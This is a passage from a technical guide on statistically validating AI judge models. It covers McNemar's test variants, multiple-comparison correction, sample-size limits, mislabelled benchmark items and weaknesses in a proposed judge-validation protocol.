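The same test on stable errors gives a very different result. In case 1, B makes a stable error on 52 pairs where the old judge doesn't, and the old judge makes one on 2 pairs where B doesn't, so z is 6.8. In case 2, the counts are 62 and 12, and z is 5.8. The developer therefore needs to test both outcomes.

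The version of the test matters when few pairs differ. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe 161 cancer patients, 16 of whom had a complete response only after an extra treatment and 6 only before it. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.033, but the "exact" version gives 0.053. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.035 here. Across 9,595 simulated settings with no real difference, the mid-p test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, while the exact test's averaged 2%. Yang and colleagues and Rao and Callison-Burch both used the exact version, so they may have missed some small differences between judges.

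Running many tests creates the opposite problem. Four cues, two kinds of pair and two outcomes make 16 tests. If they were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%. Holm's correction reduces this risk by setting a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value (0.05 divided by the number of tests) and relaxing it slightly for each larger one. The procedure stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

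*Judging the Judges*, for example, tested 20 combinations of judge and bias-reduction method, and five had p-values below 0.05. The two smallest were below 0.0001, and the others were 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.011. The first four corrected thresholds are 0.0025, 0.0026, 0.0028 and 0.0029, so the first three results pass and the fourth, at 0.004, fails. The correction reduces statistical power somewhat, which is a good reason to choose a few main comparisons in advance.

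### How many pairs are enough

A rate of 50% measured on 200 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, calculated as 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200). Halving that margin takes 800 pairs. More runs per pair make each pair's category more certain but do little to reduce the uncertainty from having only 200 pairs.

For a comparison between two judges, the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is roughly

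2.8 × √(d / n)

where n is the number of pairs and d is the share of pairs on which the judges' results differ. If d is 12.5%, this is 7 points with 200 pairs and 5 points with 400. That is in line with the 4 to 5 points that *Judging the Judges* gives for its 400 pairs. If d is 30%, 200 pairs can reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points. B's 25-point rise in stable errors is well above these limits, but a 3-point rise would probably go unnoticed. A non-significant result on a set this small doesn't show that a new judge is safe.

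### What a few wrong labels can do

Suppose a third candidate, judge C, makes 5 stable errors on the cue-opposed pairs, compared with 15 for judge A, and the two judges have no errors in common. McNemar's test gives a z of 2.2 in C's favour. Now suppose that 10 of the 200 labels wrongly favour the shorter answer, and that A consistently disagreed with all 10 while C consistently agreed. After the labels are corrected, A has 5 stable errors and C has 15, so the test gives a z of 2.2 in A's favour.

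Correcting these labels also moves the 10 pairs into the cue-aligned group, because the longer answer is now labeled as the better one. Wrong labels can therefore distort both the error count and the estimate of a default.

An error rate of 5% is realistic. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) analysed the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and JudgeBench, and flagged 874 items on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the label. GPT-5.4, drawing on several strong models' opinions, judged that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These figures suggest that 6% to 7% of all the items have one of these problems. The estimate relies on models' opinions, so it may miss errors that strong models share.

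Some label errors also follow a cue. In one part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the answer labelled as better is deliberately short, and the other is detailed but contains a planted flaw. Land and Bikel found that the missing detail sometimes mattered more than the flaw. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the low reversal rate on JudgeBiasBench, agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers had optimised too closely for them. Freshly written pairs reduce this risk.

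To limit the damage, adjudicators can re-examine every pair on which either judge consistently disagrees with the label, without knowing which judge disagreed. They should also re-examine a random sample of the remaining pairs. Otherwise they will find only the label errors that wrongly count against a judge, and miss those where both judges made the same mistake as the label.

### The five-step validation protocol

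Norman and colleagues propose a shorter procedure, which they call a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. Before using a judge, a developer should:

1. report Cohen's kappa alongside the match rate, and treat kappa as the main figure
2. run both orders and report position bias
3. measure repeat agreement over at least three runs at temperature 0, without stored responses
4. use at least two benchmarks, one labelled for preference and one for correctness
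5. check that position bias is below 0.10 if the repeat coefficient is above 0.95, before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol takes little extra work because it uses existing benchmarks, and it would stop a developer from choosing Qwen 3 8B for its repeatability. But the check on highly stable judges covers only position. A judge that always picks the longer answer would pass it, and judge B probably would too. With the order randomised, judge B's kappa on the 400 pairs would be 0.48, compared with 0.43 for the old judge, so the replacement would also score higher on the protocol's main measure.

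The correctness benchmark in step 4 could expose B only if it contains enough cue-opposed pairs. The protocol sets no minimum kappa. Norman and colleagues also recommend giving length bias less prominence in standard comparisons, because they found near-zero correlations between length and verdicts. Those correlations don't rule out a default.

The check can miss a problem even for position. Position bias is an average over all pairs, so a preference for the first answer on some pairs cancels a preference for the second on others. Minimax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 on MT-Bench but changed 18.1% of its verdicts after an order swap.

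The measure also seems to count ties as bias. If a judge always names a winner, its position bias can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change, because each changed verdict adds at most one extra win for a position. Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9% of its verdicts, which would limit its bias to about 0.095, but the published figure is 0.192. The measure probably treats a tie as a comparison that the first answer didn't win. If a perfectly consistent judge declared ties on 20% of pairs, the first answer would win 40% of comparisons instead of 50%, and the resulting bias of 0.10 would fail the check. Qwen 3 8B's preference for one position may therefore be weaker than 0.192 suggests, although its changed verdicts show that order affects it.

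Two changes would fix most of this. Step 2 should report the share of verdicts that change after a swap, and step 5 should require the three-way sorting for every important cue, regardless of the judge's repeat agreement.

### When the result is hard to interpret

Cues often conflict, for instance when the worse answer is longer but the better one has clearer formatting. Separating the effects of two cues takes four groups of pairs, or 800 pairs at 200 per group. Four cues would take 3,200 pairs, or about 1,600 hours of raters' time at half an hour per pair. Editing the answers so that they differ in only one cue is usually more practical. If neither is possible, the developer can conclude that the judge favours long, well-formatted answers, but not which feature is responsible.

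The developer leaves pairs with disputed labels out of the main count but can score them separately under each defensible reading of the principle. If judge A beats the old judge whether "honest" means accurate or forthcoming, the dispute doesn't affect the choice. If A wins under one reading and loses under the other, the two judges may be applying different principles, and the developer has to decide which principle to use.

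If a new judge makes as many stable errors on the cue-aligned pairs as on the cue-opposed ones, length probably isn't the cause, but another cue or a mistaken belief could be. Errors that cluster on one topic suggest a mistaken belief. The developer can test this by adding the relevant fact to the prompt, such as a note for the Moon question that the wall is too narrow to see from the lunar surface.

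The test needs an irrelevant fact as a control, because any added text can affect a judge. Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of two models the same facts about each proposal, to see whether a difference in knowledge explained why the versions scored differently. The gap hardly changed, and irrelevant facts reduced it at least as much as relevant ones did. Their facts covered only about 5% of the proposals' known flaws, so a fact that directly addresses the error is a stronger test. If that fact corrects the verdict and an irrelevant one of the same length doesn't, the judge probably lacked the knowledge. The judge may still be a good replacement if the developer supplies reference material on the topic or sends pairs about it to a different judge.
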